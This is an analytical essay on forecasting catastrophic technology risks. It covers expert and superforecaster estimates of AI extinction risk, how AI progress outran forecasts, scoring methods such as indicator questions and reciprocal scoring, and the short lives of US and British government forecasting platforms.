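According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. They were furthest apart on AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

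| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 0.8 per cent. The organisers asked about this in a separate survey afterwards because the funders feared open discussion might spread dangerous ideas.

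In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of argument hardly changed participants' minds. They find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if participants were looking to confirm what they already believed. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, when mistakes might soon have embarrassed them. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

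There are also more mundane explanations. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement recalled waiting more than a week for replies from teammates, most of whom were identified only by anonymous usernames. One had wanted to set up calls to find the source of disagreements.

The experts were also an unusual group. About 42 per cent had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI a threat to humanity's survival, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. Another commenter noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Part of the gap between the groups' forecasts may therefore come from who signed up and who stayed, and it is misleading to summarise the result as "experts give a 3 per cent chance of extinction".

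The way a question is asked can matter even more. In a companion survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages did. An institute employee thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, since most were used to probabilities or had already made up their minds, but nobody had checked.

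Much of the disagreement about AI risk would remain even if forecasters agreed on when powerful AI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, exists by 2070. Superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent. The experts' median rose from 2 per cent to 6 per cent, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure.

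Yet when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. A research funder could have followed either group's advice and reached much the same decision. The choice of group would matter more to a regulator considering a costly ban, because the benefit of the ban depends directly on the size of the risk.

### The first results

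By September 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had badly underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when one did so. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

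The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Because the forecasters underestimated some technologies and overestimated others, a government could not have corrected their forecasts by raising them all.

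Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individuals did not beat two very simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend formula either. Many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen, and simple formulas are hard to beat on those. An agency should still compare any forecast it buys with a trend line, which costs nothing.

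The institute found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on these questions and views about long-run risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not reliably more or less worried than the rest. With only 38 questions, the test could have missed a modest relationship. But Hickman's idea has not worked yet, and nobody can currently use the short-run record to judge whose probability of extinction deserves more trust.

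The AI results suggest that superforecasters' estimates of AI risk were too low by their own reasoning, because they underestimated the pace of progress and thought the risk would be higher if AGI came by 2070. But a typical superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would have raised their estimate only to about 1 per cent, half of what the experts estimated without that assumption.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

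Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on them. They worry more about what the milestones mean. Metaculus forecasters once gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the resolution criteria required only good results in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought policymakers could learn very little from it.

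Narayanan is also a co-author of a large project to forecast such milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to survey AI specialists every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe the first three rounds. The 339 experts included highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The median expert expected that by 2030:

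- generative AI would assist with 18 per cent of US working hours, up from about 4 per cent in late 2024
- AI would use 7 per cent of US electricity, up from about 1 per cent
- 15 per cent of adults would use AI for companionship every day, up from 6 per cent
- self-driving cars would provide 20 per cent of US ride-hailing trips.

The experts disagreed a lot around these medians. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. But a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 per cent, and another quarter put it below 30 per cent.

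The institute at first misdescribed one result. It reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance that by 2030 the world would be closest to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days. But the experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the closest match in 2030. Someone could be almost certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid" while thinking the scenario very unlikely. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed this out. The probability the experts gave to rapid progress can't be worked out from their answers, so the figure can't be compared with the predictions of AI company leaders, as it was in the original report.

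The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months the average expert rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average superforecaster rating from 7.50 to 7.89. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The survey's definition of AGI covered only non-physical work, unlike the one used in 2022, so the answers cannot be used to measure how far opinion has moved since then.

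### Forecasts for 2026, and what happened

Some of the panel's short-term forecasts can already be compared with events. One concerns the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. LEAP asked about the horizon at 80 per cent success. METR's more widely quoted figure is for 50 per cent success and is longer, so comparing the forecasts with it would make them look less accurate than they were.

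Two other measures in the table are tests of AI models. LiveCodeBench Pro consists of hard programming problems, and FrontierMath contains mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student days. The programming forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The revenue comparison and the FrontierMath result come from the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

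| Measure | Median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 hours, by end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Experts 14% in 2026 and 33% by end of 2030 | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| FrontierMath | Experts 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
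| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The time-horizon forecast went out of date fastest. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and experts expected it to rise by 1.9 hours by the end of the year. Most of that increase had happened before the survey closed.

The surprise in the programming result amounts to only a few problems. As one reader pointed out, the hard set contained just 15, of which experts had expected a model to solve about two, and it solved five. The top four earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems, so the new model added only two to the total.

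A forecast about working hours is harder to judge. Todd reports that most people expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work by the end of 2025 and that the true figure was 5.7 per cent. But part of the apparent error may come from a revision to the starting figure. Murphy and colleagues had shown their panel a starting figure of 2 per cent, from an early version of a study whose later version implied about 4.

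Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

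Todd's review is informal, and he argued in early 2025 that AGI might come by 2030, so he has some stake in showing that the doubters were wrong. But he also judges his own forecasts too slow, and forecasters got some things right. Most expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none.

Forecasts for a single year also look better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7 per cent. The forecast for a test of simple computer use was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6 per cent. The forecast for a test of hacking skill was 20 percentage points too low.

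Todd blames his early errors mainly on how he handled the speed-up in AI progress in 2024. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between it and the slower one. If other forecasters did the same, their misses on mathematics, programming and revenue are closer to one mistake than to three independent ones. A government that responded by doubling every future forecast would risk missing in the other direction if progress slowed. It would do better to ask forecasters for wide ranges and to ask again every few months.

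### Indicator questions

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes two proposals for connecting the distant risks that governments care about with something that forecasters can be scored on soon.

In one method, experts begin with a distant outcome and look for events in the next few years, called indicators, that would make it more or less likely. They try to choose indicators closely related to the outcome but not to each other, since five questions that always get the same answer are no better than one. Forecasters then estimate the probability of each indicator, and of the distant outcome if that indicator does or doesn't occur. As it becomes clear which indicators have occurred, everyone can see who was right about them and revise their view of the risk.

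Suppose a forecaster gives a 2 per cent chance to some AI catastrophe by 2100, and consider two possible indicators, with invented numbers:

| Indicator | Probability | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not | Average change in her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down a national power grid for a day by 2028 | 10% | 11% | 1% | 1.8 points |
| An AI model gets top marks in a named law exam by 2028 | 90% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0.18 points |

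Her numbers are consistent because the two possible risks in each row, weighted by their probabilities, average 2 per cent. The cyberattack question is ten times as informative by this measure. If she could follow only one question, she should follow that one, even though it will probably resolve as "no" and lower her estimate by one percentage point.

An indicator that is useful to one forecaster might still not settle a disagreement between two, because they have to expect different results. Suppose a worried forecaster gives a cyberattack a 50 per cent chance and a sceptic gives it 5 per cent. If the attack happens, everyone should move towards the worried forecaster's view, which made it ten times as likely. If both had said 30 per cent, neither result would favour either of them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the people most and least concerned about AI in the 2022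 tournament agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. The results of those indicators are therefore unlikely to show which group was right about extinction.

Hickman mentions a follow-up project in which worried and sceptical forecasters worked together to find out why they disagreed. Much of the disagreement came from basic differences in worldview, which short-run questions may never resolve.

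The method also leaves its most important step untested. Forecasters can be scored on whether the cyberattack happens, but not on the claim that it would raise the risk of catastrophe to 11 per cent, so they could be excellent at predicting the indicators and still be wrong about the risk. Officials can avoid this problem by choosing indicators that matter in their own right, such as a day-long blackout. A government would want to know the chance of one even if it had no bearing on extinction.

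### Scoring without an outcome

The second fix, reciprocal scoring, rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Karger and colleagues propose randomly assigning very accurate forecasters to separate teams and asking each team to predict the other's median answer to a question, such as the probability of an engineered pandemic within 25 years. The organisers can score the predictions as soon as both teams have answered.

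The argument for paying forecasters to guess each other's opinions is that a forecaster who can't talk to the other team, but knows that its members are skilled and careful, has no better way to predict their answer than to work out the right answer herself. If everyone reasons like this, they all report their honest best estimates. The teams could instead agree in advance to answer 5 per cent to every question, or all lazily choose round numbers. Random assignment and separation of the teams are meant to make such schemes impractical.

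The weak point is easy to see in the formula. Suppose the forecaster reports a probability r, the other team's median turns out to be m, and she pays a squared penalty, as in the Brier score. Her expected penalty is

(r − E[m])² + Var(m)

where E[m] is the value of m that she expects on average and Var(m) is her uncertainty about it. She can't change the second term, so she does best by reporting E[m]. This equals her own belief only if she expects the others, on average, to share it. If she privately believes that the risk is 10 per cent but expects a median of 2 per cent, she should report 2 per cent. Honesty would add 0.0064 to her expected penalty. The Brier score rewards a lone dissenter who turns out to be right, but reciprocal scoring can't, because it never finds out who was right.

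In a randomised experiment on questions with checkable answers, forecasters under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those under ordinary Brier scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this result but doubt that it extends to questions about extinction, because the method assumes that more effort brings people closer to the truth, which may not hold where there is hardly any evidence to study. They also point out that the 2022 tournament published its medians, so future participants could score well by adjusting those numbers slightly, and forecasts would converge even if nobody had learned anything.

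That tournament used a version of the method for questions beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others' forecasts best were less worried than the rest. The top fifth of superforecasters gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a median probability of 0.088 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent for all superforecasters. Among AI experts the figures were 0.24 per cent and 3 per cent, although the top fifth was only five people.

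The superforecasters' lower estimates are not necessarily better. Hadshar reports that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers. Superforecasters are a small community and have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so they may have known what their friends thought.

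Reciprocal scoring also fails to reveal mistakes that everyone shares. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of AI winning a mathematics gold medal by 2025 at about 2 per cent, so a participant asked to predict their forecast would have scored best by giving that figure. A participant who correctly expected the medal would have gained nothing from that foresight, and the group would have looked accurate until July 2025.

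The next large group of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030. Researchers can then check whether the people who best predicted their colleagues' forecasts in 2022 were also better at predicting events eight years ahead. Most of the forecasters will have ended their careers before their forecasts about 2100 can be checked directly.

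## Publicly funded forecasting institutions

Whoever scores the tournament's 2030 questions will need the original forecasts, the resolution criteria and money to judge the answers, but most research grants run out long before then. This is one reason some reformers want governments to fund a standing forecasting body, an organisation with its own yearly budget, forecasters, question-writers and public record of accuracy. Unlike a tournament, which ends when its organisers announce the winners, a standing body could answer a health ministry's question this year, score the answer next year, and continue taking questions from later ministers.

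### The argument for a standing body

The case for publicly funded forecasting institutions rests on three claims: private organisations supply too few forecasts because forecasts are a public good, a track record takes years to build, and independence protects forecasts that ministers dislike.

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to keep from people who haven't paid. A published probability of an engineered epidemic fits this definition well. Hospitals, insurers and foreign governments could all use it, so none of them has much reason to pay for it alone. A company that buys a forecast will often keep it private, because it is worth more if rivals don't have it.

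Many forecasts are already free, and the rest are getting cheap. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems that match the best human forecasters. He adds that prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest, and that people game the resolution criteria. The case for funding forecasting as a public good is therefore strongest for writing and judging questions, which cheap forecasts still depend on. For instance, only people in government can settle a question whose answer is in a classified file.

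How long it takes to build a track record depends on the questions. An organisation that asks 500 questions about next month can learn a lot in a month, but policy questions come more slowly. A crowd-forecasting platform that ended up at RAND scored 298 questions over seven seasons, according to RAND's archive of the site. Suppose the crowd's forecasts had been spread evenly across ten levels of probability, so that about 30 of them were at 10 per cent. About three of those 30 events would happen if the crowd was well calibrated, and about six if such events really happened 20 per cent of the time. But even a perfectly calibrated crowd would see six or more about 7 per cent of the time by chance. After seven seasons, officials could only just begin to tell whether the risks the crowd put at 10 per cent were really 20 per cent.

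That is a good reason not to close a platform every few years, which is what the United States has done.

### What happened to the American programmes

Perry World House lists 14 forecasting programmes that US security agencies started between 1994 and 2021. It gives closing years for 11 of them, which lasted a median of four years. Two of the other three have also ended. The only one that may still be running is the oldest, the Political Instability Task Force, which uses statistics from many countries to forecast political instability and was still active in 2022. It is also the only programme on the list that belongs to the Central Intelligence Agency, which can use such forecasts itself. Research agencies ran nearly all the others.

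The main programmes that asked crowds for probabilities, apart from the ACE tournament, were these:

| Programme | Who ran it | Years | Size or scope | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Community Prediction Market | IARPA | 2010–2020 | About 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people | Funding ended |
| SciCast | George Mason University, for IARPA | 2013–2015 | Science and technology questions | Research programme ended |
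| Foretell | Georgetown University | From 2020 | About 1,000 members | Became INFER |
| INFER | University of Maryland and Cultivate Labs | 2022–2024 | Public site, with classified sites planned | Became RAND's programme |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | RAND and Cultivate Labs | From 2024 | 32,565 forecasts in 2024 | Closed after May 2025 |
| Cosmic Bazaar | British government | From 2020 | 2,000 forecasters by 2023 | Unclear after January 2024 |

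The Intelligence Community Prediction Market was open to government employees and contractors with top-secret clearance, who took part voluntarily. It lasted ten years, which is a long time for a research project, but it never became anything else. IARPA's job is to develop new tools for the intelligence agencies, and it has no mandate to run finished ones. Somebody else had to adopt the market, and nobody did. (When Samotin and colleagues looked into why crowd forecasts went unused, one of their hypotheses was that analysts had no professional incentive to use them.)

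SciCast is the nearest American precedent for a public body that forecasts technology risks. It was the main project in an IARPA programme called Forecasting Science and Technology, and the agency hoped that tracking scientific developments would help it identify new weapons and technologies that terrorists or hackers might use. The programme closed after two years, which is far too short for this subject. It would have ended too early to score, for example, a 2014 forecast about what gene editing would make possible by 2020.

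*Keeping Score*, a 2021 white paper by Michael Horowitz, Julia Ciocca, Lauren Kahn and Christian Ruhl of Perry World House, gives three reasons why American forecasting programmes kept ending. Perry World House repeats them in its 2022 roadmap. Some programmes improved the science of forecasting but had no clear intended user. Officials also find it harder to see the benefit of a better probability than of a stealth aircraft. Finally, research agencies stop funding a technology before it is mature enough for the departments that might buy it, a gap that defence officials call "the valley of death".

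The roadmap mostly blames the "valley of death" between research and operational use. This explanation is convincing for SciCast but less so for the classified market, which was hardly immature after ten years and 190,000 forecasts. That market instead lacked an office that would have objected to its closure.

### From Foretell to RAND

Foretell began outside government, at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group that advises on technology policy. Its organisers wanted to know about the future of the AI industry and of relations between the United States and China, which is too large a subject for one question. According to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future*, they wrote three scenarios: a tense balance between the two countries, an easing of tensions while a global AI industry grew, and a breakdown of globalisation in which AI became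 increasingly national. They then asked the crowd to forecast quantities that would differ between the scenarios, such as the level of US–China trade and the size of the Defense Department's AI research grants.

The early forecasts pointed towards rising tension and more military spending on AI. The method improves on a foresight exercise by letting a judge score part of it, but it depends on choosing the right quantities. For example, a recession could reduce trade between the two countries, and forecasters who predicted the fall would score well even though it gave little evidence about which scenario the world was in. Unlike a pilot project, a standing body would have time to find and replace misleading quantities.

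In autumn 2021 the National Intelligence Council, which writes the US government's most authoritative intelligence assessments, announced that it would launch a crowd-forecasting platform. Perry World House lists INFER, Foretell's successor, as that platform. The plan was to start with a public site and add classified government sites later. But INFER's seed money came from Open Philanthropy, a private foundation, according to RAND (2024). When RAND took over the programme in February 2024, its announcement still described the classified sites only as a goal INFER had set for the future.

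RAND expanded its use of the platform. RAND (2024) reports that people from 66 countries made forecasts on 124 questions that year. One research team wanted to know how Russian propaganda might affect Germany's 2025 elections. Another compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND's analysts in a study of whether China could make its own advanced lithography tools, the machines that print circuits onto computer chips. RAND also hired six of the best forecasters to teach its analysts, and planned questions about bioengineered pandemics. These are sensible uses, but RAND's review mostly describes what the forecasts would help inform and gives no example of a decision that one of them changed.

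In May 2025 RAND aimed to make the programme the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions, but it has since shut the platform down. A read-only archive of the questions, results and leaderboards remains. The notice on the archive gives neither a date nor a reason for the closure. RAND's *Hear from Pro Forecasters* still describes the programme as if it were running.

RAND is still interested in forecasting. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as an addition to the methods that intelligence analysts already use, such as scenario planning. The paper discusses how agencies could use forecasts, but it does not replace a platform that produces and scores them.

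The platform published 409 questions, about a quarter of which were never scored. Forecasters wrote 183,752 explanations to go with their 200,901 forecasts, but the archive preserves only the accuracy rankings and the scored questions, with the crowd's forecast on each over time. A future body could use these to check how accurate the crowd was, but it would have to recruit a new group of forecasters.

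### A few donors

Private donors sustained these programmes. Open Philanthropy provided the founding grant for Georgetown's centre and seed money for INFER, and paid for the Perry World House roadmap recommending that the government adopt such a platform. The programmes also depended on a few people. Jason Matheny helped start the ACE tournament at IARPA, became the founding director of the Georgetown centre and later led RAND.

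This is not sinister, since somebody had to pay for the early work and Matheny had seen the evidence for forecasting at first hand. But a foundation can withdraw its funding much faster than a legislature can repeal a law. *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, about a small research group that builds tools for estimating uncertainty, describes how hard it was to raise even less than $1 million at a time. Two philanthropic funds had taken an interest in such work, one belonging to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the other to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), but both "closed fairly quickly".

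This is some of the best evidence for the public-good argument. If private demand could support public forecasting of policy questions, these programmes would have found customers to replace their donors. But they may have found none because the forecasts weren't useful enough, and a government should worry about that before it takes over their funding.

### Cosmic Bazaar

Britain's experience looked better for a while because its platform, Cosmic Bazaar, began inside the government. It belonged to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the official responsible for standards of analysis across British intelligence. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to forecast, for example, whether China would invade Taiwan by a particular date or how far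 Covid rates would fall. They could use only public information, and the site ranked them by accuracy.

In the year after the platform launched in April 2020, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, or only about eight each. Around 200 people took part regularly each month. With 30 to 40 questions open at a time, this was probably enough for a useful average forecast on each question. By February 2023 the platform had 2,000 forecasters, according to INFER (2023). INFER had agreed to put the same questions, on biofuels, AI and the future of the internet, to its own forecasters.

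Those questions are also the last clear public sign of Cosmic Bazaar. INFER closed its side of the project on 1 January 2024. The exercise seems to have been small, since the top three forecasters had answered only six questions each. There appears to be no public account of when or why the British platform closed.

In 2022, Perry World House treated Cosmic Bazaar as a success and as proof that a government could adopt crowd forecasting. Cosmic Bazaar had attracted forecasters, but Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* points out that its results were not public, so outsiders could not tell whether the forecasts were any good or whether anybody used them.

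It is hard to justify all of this secrecy. A list of questions might reveal what worries the government, but an average Brier score would not. Participants were using public information, and INFER had posted some of the same questions on an open website. The government could have published an accuracy score every year and released the less sensitive questions after they resolved. Good scores would have given the platform some defence against being closed, and taxpayers had an interest in knowing about bad ones.

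### Budget offices as a model

None of these platforms tested the claim that independence protects unwelcome forecasts, because none was both official and independent. According to Arc Digital, Tetlock has suggested that US agencies stopped running tournaments because the results showed that experienced analysts were inaccurate. He is not a neutral observer, but the motive is plausible, and an agency that owns a forecasting platform can shut it down to avoid further embarrassment.

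Governments have dealt with a similar problem in economic forecasting. British chancellors used to publish the Treasury's forecasts as their own, and had an incentive to choose optimistic ones. In 2010 the government created the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to make the official forecasts instead. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 requires the OBR to publish forecasts of the economy and public finances at least twice a year, and to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. The act also gives the OBR a right to the government information it needs. The chancellor can't appoint or dismiss the OBR's chair without the consent of a parliamentary committee.

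An ordinary forecasting platform has none of these protections. A minister who dislikes its forecasts can ignore them, keep them secret or cut the platform's budget, and hardly anyone will notice.

The OBR's history also shows that a government can bypass an independent forecaster. In September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced very large tax cuts without an OBR forecast, although the office had offered to prepare one. Government borrowing costs rose sharply, and the missing forecast became part of the scandal. Parliament later passed the Budget Responsibility Act 2024, which lets the office assess any very large tax or spending measure even if the government doesn't ask it to. A technology-risk body would need a similar power. Otherwise a government about to approve a dangerous line of virus research could avoid a forecast by not asking for one.

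Publishing errors doesn't guarantee that a forecaster corrects them. For much of its existence the OBR expected British productivity growth to recover, but growth kept falling short. The OBR discussed these errors openly, yet in November 2025 it was still lowering its estimate of long-run productivity growth, from about 1.3 per cent a year to 1 per cent. Still, anyone could see the pattern and discount the forecasts accordingly, which nobody could do for Cosmic Bazaar.

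Parts of the OBR's design wouldn't suit a body that forecasts technology risks. Economic statistics arrive every few months, so the OBR can soon check its forecasts, while a body that forecasts engineered pandemics may wait decades for an outcome. Its yearly audit would have to rely on nearer events, such as the results of DNA-screening tests or the release of an AI model with a stated capability. The 2011 Act also forbids the OBR to examine the effects of alternative policies, which keeps it out of party politics. A technology-risk body with the same restriction would be much less useful, because officials deciding whether to delay an AI model need to know what would happen if they didn't.

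A forecasting body's place in government may matter more than how it combines its forecasts. The Congressional Budget Office has made forecasts for the US Congress since the 1970s. Because it works for the legislature, a president who dislikes its estimates can't suppress them.

### Two American blueprints

After 25 interviews with policy experts and former analysts, Perry World House recommended putting a forecasting platform near the centre of the intelligence agencies, in an office such as that of the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates them all. The platform would be a prediction poll rather than a prediction market, with a classified version and an unclassified one, perhaps open to allies. Every forecast would come with some context. The agencies would also write forecasts into their standards for analysis.

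A classified forecasting platform can use secret evidence, but fewer people can join, and one interviewee recalled "a fair amount of gaming" on an earlier classified platform. An unclassified platform can draw on people across the government and help find unusually good forecasters. Another interviewee thought it would also correct a bad habit among officials, who "have been conditioned to think that classified info is gospel".

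Some members of the project's advisory group wanted to make analysts include the crowd's forecast in their reports. Officials thought this was too rigid and preferred a rule that analysts who disagree with the crowd should explain why. That seems better, because an analyst may well know something the crowd doesn't, and the reader would get both the crowd's forecast and the analyst's reason for doubting it.

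A policymaker asked for percentages rounded to the nearest five, so as not to exaggerate their precision. That is fine for elections and coups, but technology risks would need finer rounding, because a 2 per cent yearly chance of an engineered epidemic would be rounded to zero.

A forecasting platform in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would have excellent access to officials but poor protection from political pressure, because the director is a presidential appointee. In May 2025 the director, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council soon after the release of a council assessment that contradicted the president's claims about a Venezuelan gang. Gabbard's office said that it was removing political bias from intelligence. Whatever the reason, the dismissal could have made forecasting staff in the same office wary of contradicting the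 president.

It may also be the wrong place to forecast pathogen risks. At a Perry World House conference in 2021, public health experts were fairly confident that they could predict outbreaks, and thought the difficulty was getting officials to listen. The Biden administration had announced a separate national centre for forecasting epidemics that January. A technology-risk body would need close ties to health agencies such as that centre, and its staff would need to be able to talk to scientists who have no security clearance.

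The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo for the administration that took office in 2025, would put the work one step further from the government. It makes three recommendations:

1. The Director of National Intelligence should have a federally funded research centre, which is a private non-profit organisation that works mainly for the government, build a new forecasting programme.
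2. Officials who will use the forecasts should help to write the questions.
3. Agencies should put the results into their regular briefings, let policymakers request forecasts through a simple procedure, and later review whether the forecasts influenced any decisions.

The memo makes the good point that the IARPA tournaments often asked questions officials didn't care about. The tournaments were designed to measure how accurate crowds were, so they needed many questions that were easy to write and judge. A tournament can therefore produce impressive scores and still be of little use to government. The memo's second recommendation addresses this problem.

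The memo is weaker on what happens afterwards. It proposes another pilot programme but doesn't identify who would pay for the work once the pilot ended, and the usual problem with pilots is that nobody takes them over. One of the two organisations it suggests for the job, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, has since closed. Neither the memo's recommendations nor Perry World House's would give the forecasters a legal duty to publish, or a budget that an agency embarrassed by their forecasts could not cut.

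### What it would cost and what it might be worth

The forecasters themselves would cost little. RAND's selected forecasters consistently beat the rest of the crowd. RAND paid them $200 a month, according to its *RFI Pro Forecaster Program*, to update their forecasts every week or two, write explanations and attend occasional meetings. It had 50 of them in 2024. If all 50 worked every month, they cost $120,000 that year, or a little under $1,000 for each of the year's 124 questions.

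Most of the money would go on staff. Suppose a body employs 20 people to talk to officials, write questions and judge outcomes, at $200,000 each including overheads. It keeps 50 human forecasters on RAND's terms and buys AI forecasts on 1,000 questions every week at $8 per forecast, the price Alexander paid.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 20 staff | $4,000,000 |
| 52,000 AI forecasts | $416,000 |
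| 50 part-time human forecasters | $120,000 |
| Total | $4,536,000 |

A classified version would cost more because it needs secure computers and staff with security clearances, but the cost would still be tiny for a national government.

The Federation of American Scientists quotes Matheny's argument that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were multi-trillion-dollar decisions, so improving the accuracy of forecasts by one percentage point would be worth tens of billions of dollars. This can be true only when the decision is close. For example, a war might cost $3 trillion and bring benefits worth $6 trillion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A government that cares only about the money should fight if the chance of success is above 50 per cent. If officials believe the chance is 50.5 per cent when it is really 49.5, they go to war for an expected benefit of $2.97 trillion, and correcting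 the error would save the expected loss of $30 billion. If they believe the chance is 80 per cent when it is really 79, they should fight either way, so correcting the error saves nothing.

A forecasting body therefore justifies its cost on the few questions where a plausible change in the probability would change what the government does. A body costing $4.5 million a year would break even if it saved $30 billion just once in more than 6,000 years. This calculation assumes that somebody acts on the forecast, but getting people to do so has been the weakest part of every programme so far.

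One drawback of the low price is that a $4.5 million forecasting office has almost nobody to defend it in a bad year, whereas a fighter aircraft programme has contractors, military officers and members of Congress. A law requiring the office to publish its forecasts would help, because readers would miss them if they stopped.

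## Public prediction markets on technology risks

A public prediction market is harder to close than a forecasting office, because traders bring their own money and fees fund the exchange. The price is public from the first trade, so a minister who dislikes it can't keep it secret. Markets were also fairly accurate in the intelligence tournament, although teams of superforecasters were more accurate.

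People who call for markets on technology risks may want any of three policies. The government could permit private exchanges to list such questions. The government or a foundation could subsidise markets on questions of public interest. Or the government could run a market itself, as the Pentagon tried to do in 2003.

### Permitting private markets

In 2008 the main obstacle was the law, because state gambling laws made most American betting on events risky to organise. The best-known exception was the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange that had a letter of permission from the staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of derivatives. That year the economist Kenneth Arrow and 21 other scholars, including Tetlock, proposed a legal safe harbour in "The Promise of Prediction Markets", a short article in *Science*. The safe harbour, a set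 of conditions that would protect an operator from prosecution, would have covered research institutions, government agencies, and companies running markets for their own staff. They suggested limiting each participant to a modest sum, perhaps $2,000 a year, because they wanted the information in the prices and thought small stakes would be enough to produce it.

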